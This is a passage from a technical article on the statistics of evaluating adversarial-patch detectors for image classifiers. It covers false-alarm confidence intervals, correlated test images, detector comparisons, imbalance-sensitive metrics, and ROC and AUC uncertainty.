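| 288 | All INRIA test photographs | 1.04% | 1.03% |
| 800 | Kumar and Agarwal, one collection | 0.38% | 0.37% |

A detector that raised no alarm on GAP's 16 clean images could therefore still raise false alarms on one in six clean images. Even the bound for 800 images, 0.37%, is loose for some uses. At that rate, a detector checking 30 frames a second from a camera would raise about 400 false alarms an hour, counting consecutive alarms separately.

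Software may return a slightly different upper limit because the usual two-sided Clopper-Pearson interval allows only 2.5% for each tail. After no alarms on 66 images, its upper limit is 5.4% instead of 4.4%. Both are correct, but a tester should state which one a report gives.

### How many clean images a test needs

The answer depends on whether the tester wants a small margin in percentage points or a small margin relative to the rate. For a margin of w on either side, the textbook formula gives a rough plan:

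n = 1.96² × p(1 − p) / w².

If the tester expects a false-alarm rate of about 3%, a margin of error of one percentage point requires about 1,120 clean images, and a margin of half a point requires about 4,470.

A margin of one percentage point is useless for a detector with a false-alarm rate of 0.1%. At low rates, relative precision depends on the number of false alarms, x, because the standard error divided by the rate is roughly 1/√x. Sivamani, Sahay and El Gamal (2020), in *Non-Intrusive Detection of Adversarial Deep Learning Attacks via Observer Networks*, studied attacks that make faint changes across a whole image, and tested detectors on 10,000 clean images from each of two collections. Their worst result was 12 false alarms, or 0.12%, with a Wilson interval from 0.07% to 0.21%, so the upper end is three times the lower. Two of their detectors raised only two false alarms each, and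 the Clopper-Pearson interval for that count runs from 0.002% to 0.07%, a thirtyfold range. Readers can calculate these intervals because Sivamani and colleagues reported the count and the total as well as the percentage.

Under Doddington's rule of 30, a rule of thumb for relative precision, a test that produces at least 30 errors gives 90% confidence that the true error rate is within about 30% of the observed one. The 30% comes from 1.645/√30 = 0.30, where 1.645 is the multiplier for 90% confidence, as 1.96 is for 95%. At a false-alarm rate of 1%, a tester needs about 3,000 clean images to expect 30 false alarms. The invented detector falls slightly short, with 24 false alarms. With 66 clean images, a tester would see 30 false alarms only if the detector raised them on 45% of the images.

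Showing that a rate is below some limit takes fewer images, provided that none of them raises an alarm.

| False-alarm rate | Clean images for 30 expected alarms | Clean images to bound the rate at this level, with no alarms |
|---|---|---|
| 5% | 600 | 59 |
| 3% | 1,000 | 99 |
| 1% | 3,000 | 299 |
| 0.1% | 30,000 | 2,995 |

Planning a test around the figures in the last column is risky. Suppose a buyer wants evidence that a detector's rate is below 1%, and its true rate is 0.5%. With 299 clean images, the detector passes only if it raises no alarms, and the chance of that is just 22%. With 2,000 clean images, the upper bound stays below 1% for up to 12 alarms, and the same detector would pass about 79% of the time.

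### Several test images from one photograph

These sample sizes all assume that the images are independent, but many test images share a source image. Kumar and Agarwal made three noisy copies of each of the 800 clean test photographs in each collection, one with Gaussian noise, one with shot noise and one with impulse noise. This produced 2,400 noisy images without a patch per collection. If a hedge triggers the detector in the original photograph, it will probably trigger it again when light noise is added. If the three copies of every photograph always produced the same result, the 2,400 images would be no more informative than 800.

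Let r be the correlation between the results for two images made from the same source image. It is 0 if the results are independent and 1 if they always agree. With a false-alarm rate of 3%, an r of 0.8 means that if one version raises an alarm, another version of the same photograph has an 81% chance of raising one too. With m images per source, the variance of the observed rate is larger than the binomial formula gives by a factor called the design effect:

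design effect = 1 + (m − 1)r.

The factor arises because the variance of the total for one source is the sum of m variances and m(m − 1) covariances, and each covariance is r times as large as a variance. Dividing the number of images by the design effect gives the effective number of independent images. With three versions per source and an r of 0.8, the design effect is 2.6, so the 2,400 noisy images are equivalent to about 923 independent ones.

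Suppose 72 of the 2,400 images raise a false alarm, again 3%. Treating all 2,400 as independent gives a Wilson interval of 2.4% to 3.8%. Using 923 as n gives 2.1% to 4.3%, which is barely narrower than the interval from 800 separate photographs. If none of the 2,400 raises an alarm and r is unknown, the safe upper bound is 0.37%, based on 800 photographs, rather than the 0.12% that 2,400 independent images would give.

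The 0.8 in this example does not come from a published value of r for patch detectors, and r can vary widely between kinds of test. Qiu (2026), in *How Many Sources, Not Just How Many Problems*, measured the effect in language-model benchmarks. One of them, GSM-Symbolic, uses templates to generate many variants of each school mathematics problem. Scores on 100 problems from 100 templates had a standard deviation of 2.7 percentage points across random draws. With ten variants from each of ten templates, it was 9.2 points. The correlation between variants of the same problem was about 0.74. In SWE-bench Verified, a set of programming tasks from 12 software projects, the correlation between tasks from the same project was only about 0.04.

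Qiu also tested whether the design effect predicts this loss of precision on data not used to estimate the correlation. For ten templates with ten variants each, the simple formula predicted a standard deviation 2.8 times that of the spread-out test, but the measured ratio was 3.5. The formula assumes an unlimited supply of templates, but the spread-out test drew 100 of the 210 available, including 30 of the 40 at one difficulty level. Drawing so much of the pool made its scores unusually stable. Allowing for the limited pool raised the predicted ratio to 3.49. Testers need this correction when they use most of a small collection, but not when they draw 800 photographs from ImageNet's 50,000.

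### Resampling the source images

A tester can also allow for the correlation without estimating r, by bootstrapping over source images. A program draws 800 photographs at random with replacement from the original 800, so some appear more than once and others not at all. Each time it draws a photograph, it includes all the noisy versions of that photograph. It calculates the false-alarm rate for this new set and repeats the procedure, say, 10,000 times. The middle 95% of the resulting rates form the interval. Drawing the 2,400 noisy images individually would break up the groups and make the interval too narrow.

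The method has two weaknesses that matter for small clean sets. If the test produced no false alarms, every resampled set also has none, so the interval has zero width, like the textbook one. The method also needs a reasonable number of sources. In Qiu's GSM-Symbolic tests, resampling whole templates gave nominal 95% intervals that covered the true score 97% of the time with 50 templates but only 85% with ten. In SWE-bench tests that drew all 40 tasks from one project, coverage was zero because resampling a single project cannot measure differences between projects.

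Qiu got better results by estimating the correlation on separate data and widening the ordinary interval by the square root of the design effect. For average accuracy on tests concentrated in few sources, this brought coverage to between 93% and 98%. Someone testing a patch detector could similarly estimate r on a large public collection with several versions of each photograph, then apply it to the small clean set. This assumes r is similar in both sets, which the tester should check if the small set allows it.

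Video makes the problem much larger because m can be in the thousands. Twenty clean one-minute clips at 30 frames a second contain 36,000 frames. Neighbouring frames are more alike than distant ones, so r here is the average correlation over all pairs of frames in a clip. Even if that average is only 0.1, the design effect is 1 + 1,799 × 0.1, or about 181, and the 36,000 frames measure the false-alarm rate about as precisely as 199 independent images would.

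Testing one frame a second instead would leave 1,200 frames, equivalent to about 174 independent images, so the tester could skip 97% of the frames and lose little precision. Taking the same 1,200 frames from 200 clips, six from each, would reduce the design effect to 1.5 and make them equivalent to 800 independent images. Adding clips therefore improves precision much more than adding frames. The bootstrap should resample whole clips, or whole cameras if several clips come from the same camera in the same shop, because those clips' results may also be correlated.

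### Comparing two detectors

Two detectors tested on the same clean images share many of their false alarms, which makes a difference between their false-alarm rates easier to detect. Suppose detector A is the invented one, with 24 false alarms on 800 clean images, and detector B raises 32 on the same images. Both raise an alarm on 18 images, only A on 6, only B on 14, and neither on the remaining 762.

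McNemar's test uses only the 20 images on which the detectors disagree. If A and B had the same false-alarm rate, each disagreement would be like a fair coin toss. The chance of six heads or fewer in 20 tosses is 5.8%. Doubling it to allow for an equally large difference in the other direction gives the exact test's p-value, about 0.12. At the usual 0.05 threshold, the test does not establish that A raises fewer false alarms than B.

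The p-value depends heavily on how many false alarms the two detectors share. If B had raised an alarm on all 24 images that A did and on eight others, the p-value would be 0.008. If they had shared no false alarms, it would be about 0.35. Readers therefore can't run the test if a paper reports only 3% for A and 4% for B. They need the result for each image, or at least the number of images on which only one detector raised an alarm.

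The size of the difference is often more informative than the p-value. Bowyer and colleagues give the standard formula for paired data, which uses the standard error of the per-item differences between the two systems' results. Here B's rate is 1.0 percentage point higher, with a 95% interval from −0.1 to 2.1 points. That interval relies on a normal approximation and is probably a little too narrow with only 20 disagreements.

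Pairing also reduces the number of clean images a comparison requires. If the true rates are 3% and 4% and the detectors disagree as often as in this example, about 2,000 shared clean images give an 80% chance of a p-value below 0.05. Testing each detector on a separate sample would take about 5,300 clean images per detector.

Published totals are sometimes enough to settle a comparison. On effective single-patch attacks in INRIA, the reconstructed counts give SpaNN 119 correct answers out of 132 and Themis 116. McNemar's test applies to correct answers as well as false alarms. With a lead of three images, the smallest possible p-value is 0.25, reached if SpaNN was right on three images that Themis got wrong and they agreed on all the others. The test therefore cannot distinguish the two detectors on these images, however their errors overlap. SpaNN's lead over NAPGuard is 32 images, which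 is too large to be plausibly due to chance under any pattern of overlap.

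## Accuracy, precision and average precision when attacked images dominate

Many papers give no false-alarm rate, so readers have to judge a detector by its accuracy, precision or average precision. All three depend on the prevalence, π, which is the share of test images that are attacked. For accuracy, the formula is

accuracy = π × TPR + (1 − π) × (1 − FPR).

Accuracy is a weighted mean of the detection rate and the share of clean images that raise no alarm. With ten attacked images for every clean one, the share of images that are attacked, π, is 10/11, so the detection rate gets ten times as much weight as the clean-image term.

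The invented detector raises alarms on 7,600 of 8,000 attacked images and 24 of 800 clean ones, which gives it an accuracy of 95.2%. If it raised 240 false alarms instead of 24, its false-alarm rate would rise from 3% to 30%, but its accuracy would fall only to 92.7%. A program that raises an alarm on every image would have an accuracy of 90.9%.

A detector that catches 90% of patches and never raises a false alarm has an accuracy of 90.9%, the same as a program that always raises an alarm. Only the detector would be useful in a shop or a car. A developer who tunes a detector for accuracy on such a test set will accept nearly ten extra percentage points of false-alarm rate to gain one point of detection rate.

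A detector that always raises an alarm is 50% accurate on a balanced test set. *You Cannot Easily Catch Me* (2021), which presents a patch designed to be hard to detect, uses balanced sets to measure how easily a simple classifier can spot different patches. Its COCO test has 500 attacked images and their 500 clean counterparts. The paper reports that such a classifier is 90% accurate on existing patches. On a balanced set, 90% accuracy means the false-alarm rate is at most 20%. With ten attacked images per clean one, a classifier could reach the same accuracy while raising a false alarm on every clean image.

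### Working back from accuracy to false alarms

Rearranging the formula gives the false-alarm rate:

FPR = 1 − (accuracy − π × TPR) / (1 − π).

Accuracy and prevalence alone give only a range for the false-alarm rate, because the detection rate is also unknown. Kumar and Agarwal report an average accuracy of 0.85 on COCO for one version of their ViT and SGD detector, which they trained on a single patch and tested on the nine others. If they tested each patch against an equal number of clean images, the average detection rate could be anywhere from 70% to 100%, and the false-alarm rate from 0 to 30%. If they pooled the attacked images from all nine patches and used one clean set the size of a single patch's set, the detection rate would be between 83% and 94%, but the false-alarm rate could be anywhere from 0 to 100%.

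The standard deviations beside the averages suggest separate tests, and the size of the averages is weak evidence for the same conclusion. A detector that missed nearly every unfamiliar patch would score about 50% in a balanced test but only about 10% in a pooled one, and none of the 80 averages in the table for unseen patches is below 55%. The range from 0 to 30% is therefore more likely.

The 0.85 accuracy alone would fit a detector that caught every patch but raised false alarms on 30% of clean images. The same combination also scored 0.97 in the balanced test on the patch it had trained on, so its false-alarm rate in that test was at most about 6%, even if every error was a false alarm. If the unseen-patch tests used the same trained detector and the same clean images, as the description of the data split suggests, that limit applies to them too. In that case, the detector caught only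 about 70% to 76% of unfamiliar patches, and most of its errors were missed patches.

### Precision and the base-rate fallacy

Precision, the share of alarms raised on attacked images, follows from the two rates and the prevalence:

precision = π × TPR / (π × TPR + (1 − π) × FPR).

In the benchmark, 7,600 of the invented detector's 7,624 alarms are correct, a precision of 99.7%. If a camera takes a million images and one in 1,000 is attacked, then at the same detection and false-alarm rates the detector raises an alarm on 950 of the 1,000 attacked images and 29,970 of the 999,000 clean ones, so its precision is about 3%.

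Anyone who judges such a detector only by its two error rates, ignoring how rare attacks are, commits the base-rate fallacy. *The Base-Rate Fallacy and the Difficulty of Intrusion Detection* (Axelsson, 2000) illustrates it with a medical test that is right for 99% of sick people and 99% of healthy ones. If one person in 10,000 has the disease, someone who tests positive has only about a 1% chance of having it.

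Axelsson applied the argument to programs that search computer logs for break-ins. He assumed a small installation with a million log records and two intrusions a day. Each intrusion affects ten records, so two records in 100,000 show an attack. Even if the program caught every intrusion, its precision would be only 66% with a false-alarm rate of one in 100,000, and about 2% with a rate of one in 1,000.

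The detection rate affects precision much less than the false-alarm rate does. Lowering it from 100% to 70% reduces Axelsson's 66% to 58%. The same is true of the invented patch detector when one image in 1,000 is attacked. Catching every patch would raise its precision from 3.1% to 3.2%, whereas halving its false-alarm rate would raise it to 6.0%. For half of its alarms to be correct, the false-alarm rate would have to fall to about 0.095%. Axelsson considered even that share too low, citing research on power station and factory operators that suggests most people lose faith in a device well before half of its alarms are false.

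The prevalence of one in 1,000 is an assumption, like Axelsson's two intrusions a day. A tester who doesn't know the prevalence can calculate precision for several plausible values, as long as the prevalence and both rates use the same unit. If a shop merges neighbouring frames into events, all three have to be measured per event.

When the clean set is small, one or two false alarms can greatly change the result of any such calculation. If a benchmark has 8,000 attacked and 800 clean images, each clean image has to count 9,990 times to represent a prevalence of one attacked image in 1,000. At a 95% detection rate, estimated precision is then 100% with no false alarms, 43% with one and 28% with two. Without this weighting, precision on the benchmark is above 99.9% in all three cases.

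*Dos and Don'ts of Machine Learning in Computer Security* (Arp, Quiring and colleagues, 2020) examined 30 papers from leading security conferences and found at least three of ten common pitfalls in each. One pitfall is choosing unsuitable performance measures. It warns that accuracy alone is usually not enough for evaluating a detection system, and that even true and false positives can hide low precision when attacks are rare. In its example, which uses an artificial dataset with a class ratio of 1 to 100, a classifier looks excellent on other measures but has low precision.

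That remedy works when attacks are as rare in the test data as they are in real use. In a patch benchmark with ten attacked images per clean one, precision is high for almost any detector, and even the program that always raises an alarm reaches 90.9%. Adding a precision column to such a benchmark's table will make the detectors look better than they are. Precision has to be recalculated for a realistic prevalence, which requires the false-alarm rate.

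### F1 and the choice of positive class

F1 combines precision and recall into one number, their harmonic mean:

F1 = 2TP / (2TP + FP + FN).

When attacked images are the positive class, average precision leaves out true negatives, the clean images that correctly raise no alarm, so a detector gets no direct credit for them. If clean images are the positive class instead, recall is the share of clean images that raise no alarm, and precision is the share of images without an alarm that are clean. The table shows both versions for 8,000 attacked and 800 clean images.

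| Detector | Precision, attacked positive | F1, attacked positive | Precision, clean positive | F1, clean positive |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 95% detection, 24 false alarms | 99.7% | 97.3% | 66.0% | 78.5% |
| 95% detection, 240 false alarms | 96.9% | 96.0% | 58.3% | 63.6% |
| Alarm on every image | 90.9% | 95.2% | Undefined | 0% |

The F1 scores of the best and worst detectors differ by only two points when attacked images are the positive class, but the useless program scores zero when clean images are. If a paper reports F1 without naming the positive class, readers can't tell which of the two values it is, and for the invented detector they differ by 19 points.

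Precision still depends on prevalence when clean images are the positive class. The invented detector passed 776 clean images and missed 400 patches, so its precision for clean images is 66%. That figure in the table is low mostly because most of the test images are attacked. With 800 attacked images and the same two rates, the detector would miss 40 patches and its precision would be 95%. If one image in 1,000 were attacked, its precision would be 99.995%.

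### Average precision

Precision and F1 describe a detector at one alarm threshold. Average precision (AP) covers all thresholds. As the threshold falls, recall rises in steps, and AP weights the precision at each step by the gain in recall:

AP = Σ (Rₙ − Rₙ₋₁) Pₙ,

where Pₙ and Rₙ are precision and recall at the nth threshold. Take the earlier example of two attacked images scoring 0.9 and 0.5 and two clean ones scoring 0.6 and 0.2. When the threshold drops below 0.9, recall reaches one half at a precision of 1. When it drops below 0.5, recall reaches 1 at a precision of 2/3, because one of the three alarms is false. AP is therefore 0.5 × 1 + 0.5 × 2/3, or 0.83.

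If the tester makes nine more patched copies of each attacked image, and each copy gets the same score as its original, the test set has 20 attacked images and still two clean ones. Precision at the second step rises to 20/21 and AP to 0.98, although the detector has not changed. AUC stays at 0.75. If clean images were the positive class, the same copies would lower AP from 0.83 to 0.58.

Average precision (AP) rises with the share of attacked images because its baseline rises. A detector that scores images at random has a precision about equal to that share at every threshold, so its expected AP in a large test is also close to that share. This baseline is 0.5 in a balanced test and 0.909 with ten attacked images per clean one. An AP of 0.95 is far above chance in the balanced test, but less than halfway from chance to perfect in the imbalanced one. Readers cannot compare APs from two benchmarks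 without knowing the share of attacked images in each.

### Scores for boxes and masks

Patch papers also use "average precision" for scores calculated by ranking boxes instead of images. Braunegg and colleagues trained a detector to find both patches and ordinary objects, using COCO photographs with pasted patches, and tested it on APRICOT's photographs of printed ones. Its AP for patches was 0.943 when a box had to overlap the patch by at least half. A version trained to find only patches scored 0.739. They infer that learning about ordinary objects reduces false positives. It may well reduce false alarms on clean images too, but these scores don't measure that because every test photograph contains a patch.

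A detector can have a perfect AP for boxes and any false-alarm rate on clean images. Suppose it draws a correct box with a score of 0.9 and a wrong box with a score of 0.6 in each of APRICOT's 873 test photographs. All the correct boxes rank above all the wrong ones, so AP is 1. If the detector also draws a wrong box with a score of 0.6 in every clean photograph, its false-alarm rate is 100% at an alarm threshold of 0.5 and zero at a threshold of 0.7.

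Zheng and colleagues replaced AP for patch boxes with overlap scores in APDE because some defences mark irregular regions, which boxes describe badly. Their average over images, NmIoU, is undefined for an unmarked clean image. The pooled version is

SmIoU = Σ TPₙ / Σ (FPₙ + TPₙ + FNₙ),

where the sums run over all images and count pixels. A clean image can only add false positives to the denominator.

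A defence can have a lower false-alarm rate on clean images and still get a lower SmIoU. Suppose it marks 800 of the 1,000 patch pixels in each of ten attacked images, along with 200 background pixels. SmIoU is 8,000 / 12,000, or 0.67. If the benchmark also includes 100 clean images and the defence marks 200 pixels in each, SmIoU falls to 8,000 / 32,000, or 0.25. If it instead marks every pixel in one clean image and none in the other 99, SmIoU falls to 0.04 at APDE's image size of 416 by 416 pixels. Counting any marked pixel as an alarm, the false-alarm rate is 100% in the first case and 1% in the second.

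Zheng and colleagues suggest comparing the two overlap scores to find defences that mistake background for patches. PAD marks large areas of background, and these pixels weigh more heavily in SmIoU, the pooled score, so its SmIoU is lower than its NmIoU. A lower SmIoU is a reasonable warning sign, but patch size also affects the comparison. SAC has a higher SmIoU than NmIoU partly because it finds large patches more reliably than small ones, and a defence like this could mark a lot of background before its SmIoU fell below its NmIoU.

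### False alerts within clean accuracy

Research on certified defences, which come with a mathematical guarantee against patches up to a given size, usually reports "clean accuracy". This is measured only on clean images, so the number of attacked images in the benchmark does not affect it. But papers differ on whether a false alert counts as an error.

*Minority Reports Defense* (McCoyd, Park and colleagues, 2020) counts a clean image as correct only if the system labels it correctly and declares it benign. Every false alert is therefore an error, so the error rate on clean images is an upper limit on the false-alarm rate. The defence has a clean accuracy of 99.4% on MNIST, a collection of handwritten digits, so it raised false alerts on at most 0.6% of the test images.

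Xiang and Mittal (2021) follow the same rule in *PatchGuard++* without stating it. PatchGuard++ hides one region of the image's internal features at a time and classifies what remains. If any resulting prediction differs from the unmasked prediction and has a confidence above a threshold, the system returns an alert instead of a label. Lowering the threshold produces more alerts without changing the classifier, so any lost accuracy must come from correctly classified images that now trigger alerts. On ImageNet, clean accuracy falls from 62.9% at a threshold of 0.8 to 60.9% at 0.5 and 56.1% at 0.3.

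Xiang and Mittal don't report a separate false-alarm rate for PatchGuard++, but it can be bounded using the clean accuracies. At a threshold of 0.5, the system raises alerts on between 2.0% and 39.1% of clean ImageNet images. The lower bound is the drop in clean accuracy when the threshold goes from 0.8 to 0.5, and the upper bound is the share of clean images that don't get a correct label. The range is wide because clean accuracy counts both false alerts and misclassifications as errors. On ImageNette, an easier dataset with ten classes, the same calculation gives 1.6% to 4.7%.

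*Toward Patch Robustness Certification and Detection for Deep Learning Systems* (Zhou, Wei and colleagues, 2025) defines clean accuracy as the share of clean images that the classifier labels correctly, whether or not the defence raises a warning. A defence could therefore warn about every clean image without losing any clean accuracy. The paper therefore lists Xiang and Mittal's version of PatchGuard++ at 62.9% for every threshold from 0.5 to 0.8.

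Zhou and colleagues report a separate "false alert ratio", but only for clean images that the classifier labels correctly. Their defence, HiCert, classifies both the image and masked copies of it, and warns if any copy gets a different label from the original or a confidence below a set threshold. They compare it with a simpler rule, one-masking agreement, which warns only when a label differs. In the table, certified accuracy is the share of clean images that the classifier labels correctly and for which the defence is guaranteed to catch every harmful patched version. Their paper breaks clean ImageNet images down into groups, and the last column totals the groups with warnings.

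| Defence | Clean accuracy | Certified accuracy | False alert ratio | Warnings among all clean images |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One-masking agreement | 82.5% | 69.3% | 16.0% | 24.1% |
| HiCert, threshold 0.5 | 82.5% | 77.9% | 25.6% | 34.9% |
| HiCert, threshold 0.8 | 82.5% | 82.0% | 48.6% | 56.6% |
| HiCert, threshold 0.9 | 82.5% | 82.4% | 83.4% | 86.1% |

At the highest threshold, HiCert has almost the best certified accuracy possible with this classifier, and it warns about 86% of clean images. Zhou and colleagues acknowledge that a trivial detector could certify every image by warning about all of them. They accept more false alerts for the sake of safety, and they consider a warning about a misclassified clean image useful because it stops a wrong label from being used. This view suits a system meant to pass on only reliable labels. For an operator who sends a guard to look for a patch,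 those warnings are false alarms, so the last column is the relevant one.

### Balanced accuracy

Balanced accuracy gives the two groups of images equal weight:

balanced accuracy = (TPR + 1 − FPR) / 2.

The invented detector scores 96.0%. If it raised 240 false alarms instead of 24, its score would fall by 13.5 points to 82.5%, while its ordinary accuracy would fall by 2.5 points. The program that always raises an alarm scores 50%, whatever the share of attacked images.

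The formula is better than discarding attacked images until the two groups are the same size, because it uses every image. Discarding images would give the same expected score, but the detection rate would be estimated from 800 attacked images instead of 8,000.

Equal weights do nothing about the shortage of clean images. If the images are independent, the standard error of balanced accuracy is

SE = ½ √( TPR(1 − TPR)/n_attacked + FPR(1 − FPR)/n_clean ).

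For the invented detector, this standard error is 0.33 percentage points, compared with 0.23 for ordinary accuracy. The 800 clean images account for 86% of the variance, so even unlimited attacked images would reduce the standard error only to 0.30. With 66 clean images and about the same false-alarm rate, the standard error would be roughly 1.1 points. Ordinary accuracy has a smaller standard error because it gives little weight to the false-alarm rate, which the test measures least precisely.

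Balanced accuracy also gives detection rate and false-alarm rate equal weight. A detector scores 96% if it catches 92% of patches without any false alarms, but also if it catches 99% and raises false alarms on 7% of clean images. If one image in 1,000 is attacked, every alarm from the first detector is correct, compared with about one in 72 from the second.

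## ROC curves and AUC with few clean images

Balanced accuracy describes a detector at one alarm threshold. The ROC curve covers every threshold and, unlike accuracy and average precision, is not distorted by prevalence. A shortage of clean images can still make it unreliable, because its horizontal axis is the false-alarm rate, which is measured only on clean images.

### A curve from ten scores

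Suppose a detector scores six attacked images and four clean ones. The table lists the scores from highest to lowest, along with the rates that result from setting the alarm threshold just below each score.

| Score | Image | Detection rate | False-alarm rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.97 | Attacked | 1/6 | 0 |
| 0.92 | Attacked | 2/6 | 0 |
| 0.88 | Attacked | 3/6 | 0 |
| 0.80 | Clean | 3/6 | 1/4 |
| 0.74 | Attacked | 4/6 | 1/4 |
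| 0.61 | Attacked | 5/6 | 1/4 |
| 0.52 | Clean | 5/6 | 2/4 |
| 0.35 | Attacked | 1 | 2/4 |
| 0.30 | Clean | 1 | 3/4 |
| 0.12 | Clean | 1 | 1 |

With six attacked images and four clean ones, each attacked image moves the ROC curve up by 1/6, and each clean image moves it right by 1/4. The area under each step to the right is a strip 1/4 wide, and its height is the share of attacked images that score higher than that clean image. The four heights are 3/6, 5/6, 1 and 1, so the AUC is their mean, 0.83.

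The same area can be worked out from the attacked images. McDermott, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *A Closer Look at AUROC and AUPRC under Class Imbalance*, write it as

AUC = 1 − E[ FPR(t) ],

where t is the score of a random attacked image. With the threshold at each attacked image's score in turn, the false-alarm rates here are 0, 0, 0, 1/4, 1/4 and 1/2. Their mean is 1/6, which again gives 0.83.

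If an attacked and a clean image have the same score, no threshold separates them. Saito and Rehmsmeier (2015), in *The Precision-Recall Plot Is More Informative than the ROC Plot*, describe three ways to draw the curve through such a tie: up first, right first, or diagonally. Only the diagonal gives an AUC that counts a tie as half a correct ranking. The choice matters for detectors that often return the same score. Byrd Victorica and colleagues scored each image by NAPGuard's most confident patch box, so all images without a box presumably share the lowest score. If so, the right-hand part of the curve is a straight line that contains no information about how the detector ranks those images.

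### Why imbalance alone does not bias the curve

Drawing more attacked images at random from the same population does not change the average detection rate or false-alarm rate at any threshold. A test set with ten attacked images per clean one therefore still gives the correct AUC on average.

In *The receiver operating characteristic curve accurately assesses imbalanced datasets*, Richardson, Trevizani and colleagues (2024) simulated classifiers by drawing scores for positive and negative items from two fixed normal distributions. They kept the total at 10,000 items and varied the share of positives from 50% to 1%. Over 1,000 repetitions, each classifier's median AUC was the same at every ratio, but the area under the precision-recall curve changed drastically.

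An estimated AUC is less certain when one group is small, though its average doesn't change. For the middle of the three classifiers, which has a true AUC of about 0.76, the score distributions imply a standard error of 0.005 with 5,000 positives and 0.024 with 100. In a patch benchmark, the small group is usually the clean images.

### Steps of one clean image

With n clean images, the measured false-alarm rate can only be 0, 1/n, 2/n and so on. At GAP's hardest level, the ROC curve has 584 possible steps up but only 16 to the right, one for each clean image. Byrd Victorica and colleagues attribute the abrupt jumps in their GAP curves to the small number of clean images.

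The ROC curve contains no information about false-alarm rates between zero and its first step. With 66 clean images, the number that SpaNN's published accuracies on INRIA imply, the first step is at 1.5%. To report the detection rate at a false-alarm rate of at most 1%, a tester therefore can't allow any false alarms. The threshold has to be at the highest clean score, and the reported detection rate is the share of attacked images that score higher than that one clean image.

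Suppose a detector's scores on clean images follow a normal distribution with a standard deviation of 1, and its scores on attacked images follow the same distribution shifted up by 2.33. This detector has a true AUC of 0.95 and catches 50% of attacked images at a true false-alarm rate of 1%. Now suppose a tester measures it with 66 random clean images and an unlimited number of attacked ones, setting the threshold just high enough that no clean image triggers a false alarm. In the middle 90% of such tests, the detection rate ranges from 20% to 73%. In about half of all tests, the threshold's true false-alarm rate is above 1%.

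With 800 clean images, a 1% limit allows eight false alarms, so the threshold is at the ninth-highest clean score. The middle 90% of detection rates then runs from 42% to 59%, which is still a wide range for a benchmark that may rank detectors by a few percentage points.

### The standard error of AUC

In 1982, Hanley and McNeil, in *The Meaning and Use of the Area under a Receiver Operating Characteristic*, published a formula for the uncertainty of AUC that is still in common use. For an AUC of A, with m attacked and n clean images, the variance is

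Var = [ A(1 − A) + (m − 1)(Q₁ − A²) + (n − 1)(Q₂ − A²) ] / (mn).

Q₁ is the chance that two random attacked images both outscore the same random clean image. Q₂ is the chance that one random attacked image outscores two random clean ones. As the number of attacked images grows without bound, the variance approaches

(Q₁ − A²) / n,

which only more clean images can reduce.

Readers of a published AUC rarely know Q₁ and Q₂. Hanley and McNeil's shortcut estimates them from the AUC alone:

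Q₁ = A / (2 − A) and Q₂ = 2A² / (1 + A).

These expressions are exact if the scores in both groups follow exponential distributions. The table applies them to an AUC of 0.95 with 66 clean images. The last column instead uses the normal distributions from the earlier example, which have the same AUC.

| Attacked images | Standard error, exponential scores | Standard error, normal scores |
|---|---|---|
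| 66 | 0.020 | 0.017 |
| 660 | 0.008 | 0.013 |
| Unlimited | 0.006 | 0.012 |

The two models give nearly the same error for a balanced test but differ by a factor of two when attacked images are unlimited. In the exponential model, clean scores are bunched together and attacked scores are spread out, so most of the random error comes from the attacked images and disappears as their number grows. If the spreads were reversed, the error would approach 0.019 instead. The shortcut can therefore make an AUC look far too certain when a test has many attacked images and few clean ones.

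The formula also assumes that all images are independent, so 660 attacked images made from 66 photographs reduce the error less than 660 separate photographs would.

*Comparing the areas under two or more correlated receiver operating characteristic curves* (DeLong, DeLong and Clarke-Pearson, 1988) describes a way to estimate the standard error of the AUC without assuming a shape for the score distributions. The method computes the share of attacked images that score higher than each clean image, and the share of clean images that score lower than each attacked image. It then divides the variance of each list of shares by the list's length, adds the two results, and takes the square root. In the ten-score example, the clean images contribute 0.0139 to the sum and the attacked images 0.0069, which gives a standard error of 0.14. Stata's *roctab* command uses this method by default and offers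 Hanley and McNeil's as an option.

Both methods fail when a detector separates the two groups perfectly, because the estimated variance is then zero however small the test was. In *AD²*, Sahu, Hazra and colleagues (2026) report an AUC of 1.0 for a detector of attacks on a self-driving car's cameras, such as blurring and electromagnetic interference. Their test set had 1,780 clean samples from a single simulated route, so a standard error of zero would be no evidence of how the detector would do on other roads.

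Bootstrapping over source photographs accounts for the correlation between clean and patched copies of the same photograph. Liezenga and colleagues tested AutoDetect on both copies of every photograph, so each resampled set should include both or neither. If a busy scene raises the scores of both copies, a formula that treats them as independent will usually overstate the standard error of AUC. The bootstrap doesn't help when the scores separate clean and patched images perfectly, because every resampled set would also have an AUC of 1.

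Comparing two detectors on the same images also requires allowing for the correlation between their AUCs, as *A method of comparing the areas under receiver operating characteristic curves* (1983) explains. If the standard errors are s₁ and s₂ and the correlation between the two AUCs is r, the standard error of the difference is

√( s₁² + s₂² − 2r s₁s₂ ).

On MilCivVeh, AutoDetect's AUC is 0.941 and PAD's is 0.902, and the paper gives no intervals for either. If the test portion had 150 photographs, about a tenth of the collection, Hanley and McNeil's approximation would give standard errors of 0.014 and 0.018. AutoDetect's lead of 0.039 would then be 1.7 standard errors if the two AUC estimates were uncorrelated, short of the usual 1.96, and 2.3 if their correlation were 0.5. Liezenga and colleagues could use the scores of individual images to test whether the lead is significant.

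### A stable AUC and an unstable corner

AUC averages over all clean images, so replacing one of 66 can change it by at most 1/66, or about 0.015. The detection rate at zero false alarms, which is the left edge of the ROC curve, depends on the highest-scoring clean image, and replacing that image can change the rate by almost any amount.

In the example with normal scores, the middle 90% of tests with 66 clean images give AUCs from roughly 0.93 to 0.97. In the same tests, the detection rate without false alarms ranges from 20% to 73%. A narrow confidence interval around the AUC therefore doesn't mean that the detection rate at a strict false-alarm limit is reliable.

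The bootstrap works poorly at the zero-false-alarm end of the ROC curve. In about 63% of resampled sets, the highest clean score is the same as in the original set, and in the rest it is lower. Resampling only the clean images can therefore leave the detection rate at zero false alarms unchanged or raise it, but can't lower it. The resulting interval doesn't account for the possibility that another sample would contain a clean image with a higher score.

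Partial AUC concentrates on the low-false-alarm region by measuring the area only up to a chosen false-alarm rate, f. Richardson and colleagues recommend it when only the highest-scoring items matter, and they use a limit of 10%. To make the result easier to read, they apply the McClish correction:

scaled partial AUC = ½ [ 1 + (area − f²/2) / (f − f²/2) ].

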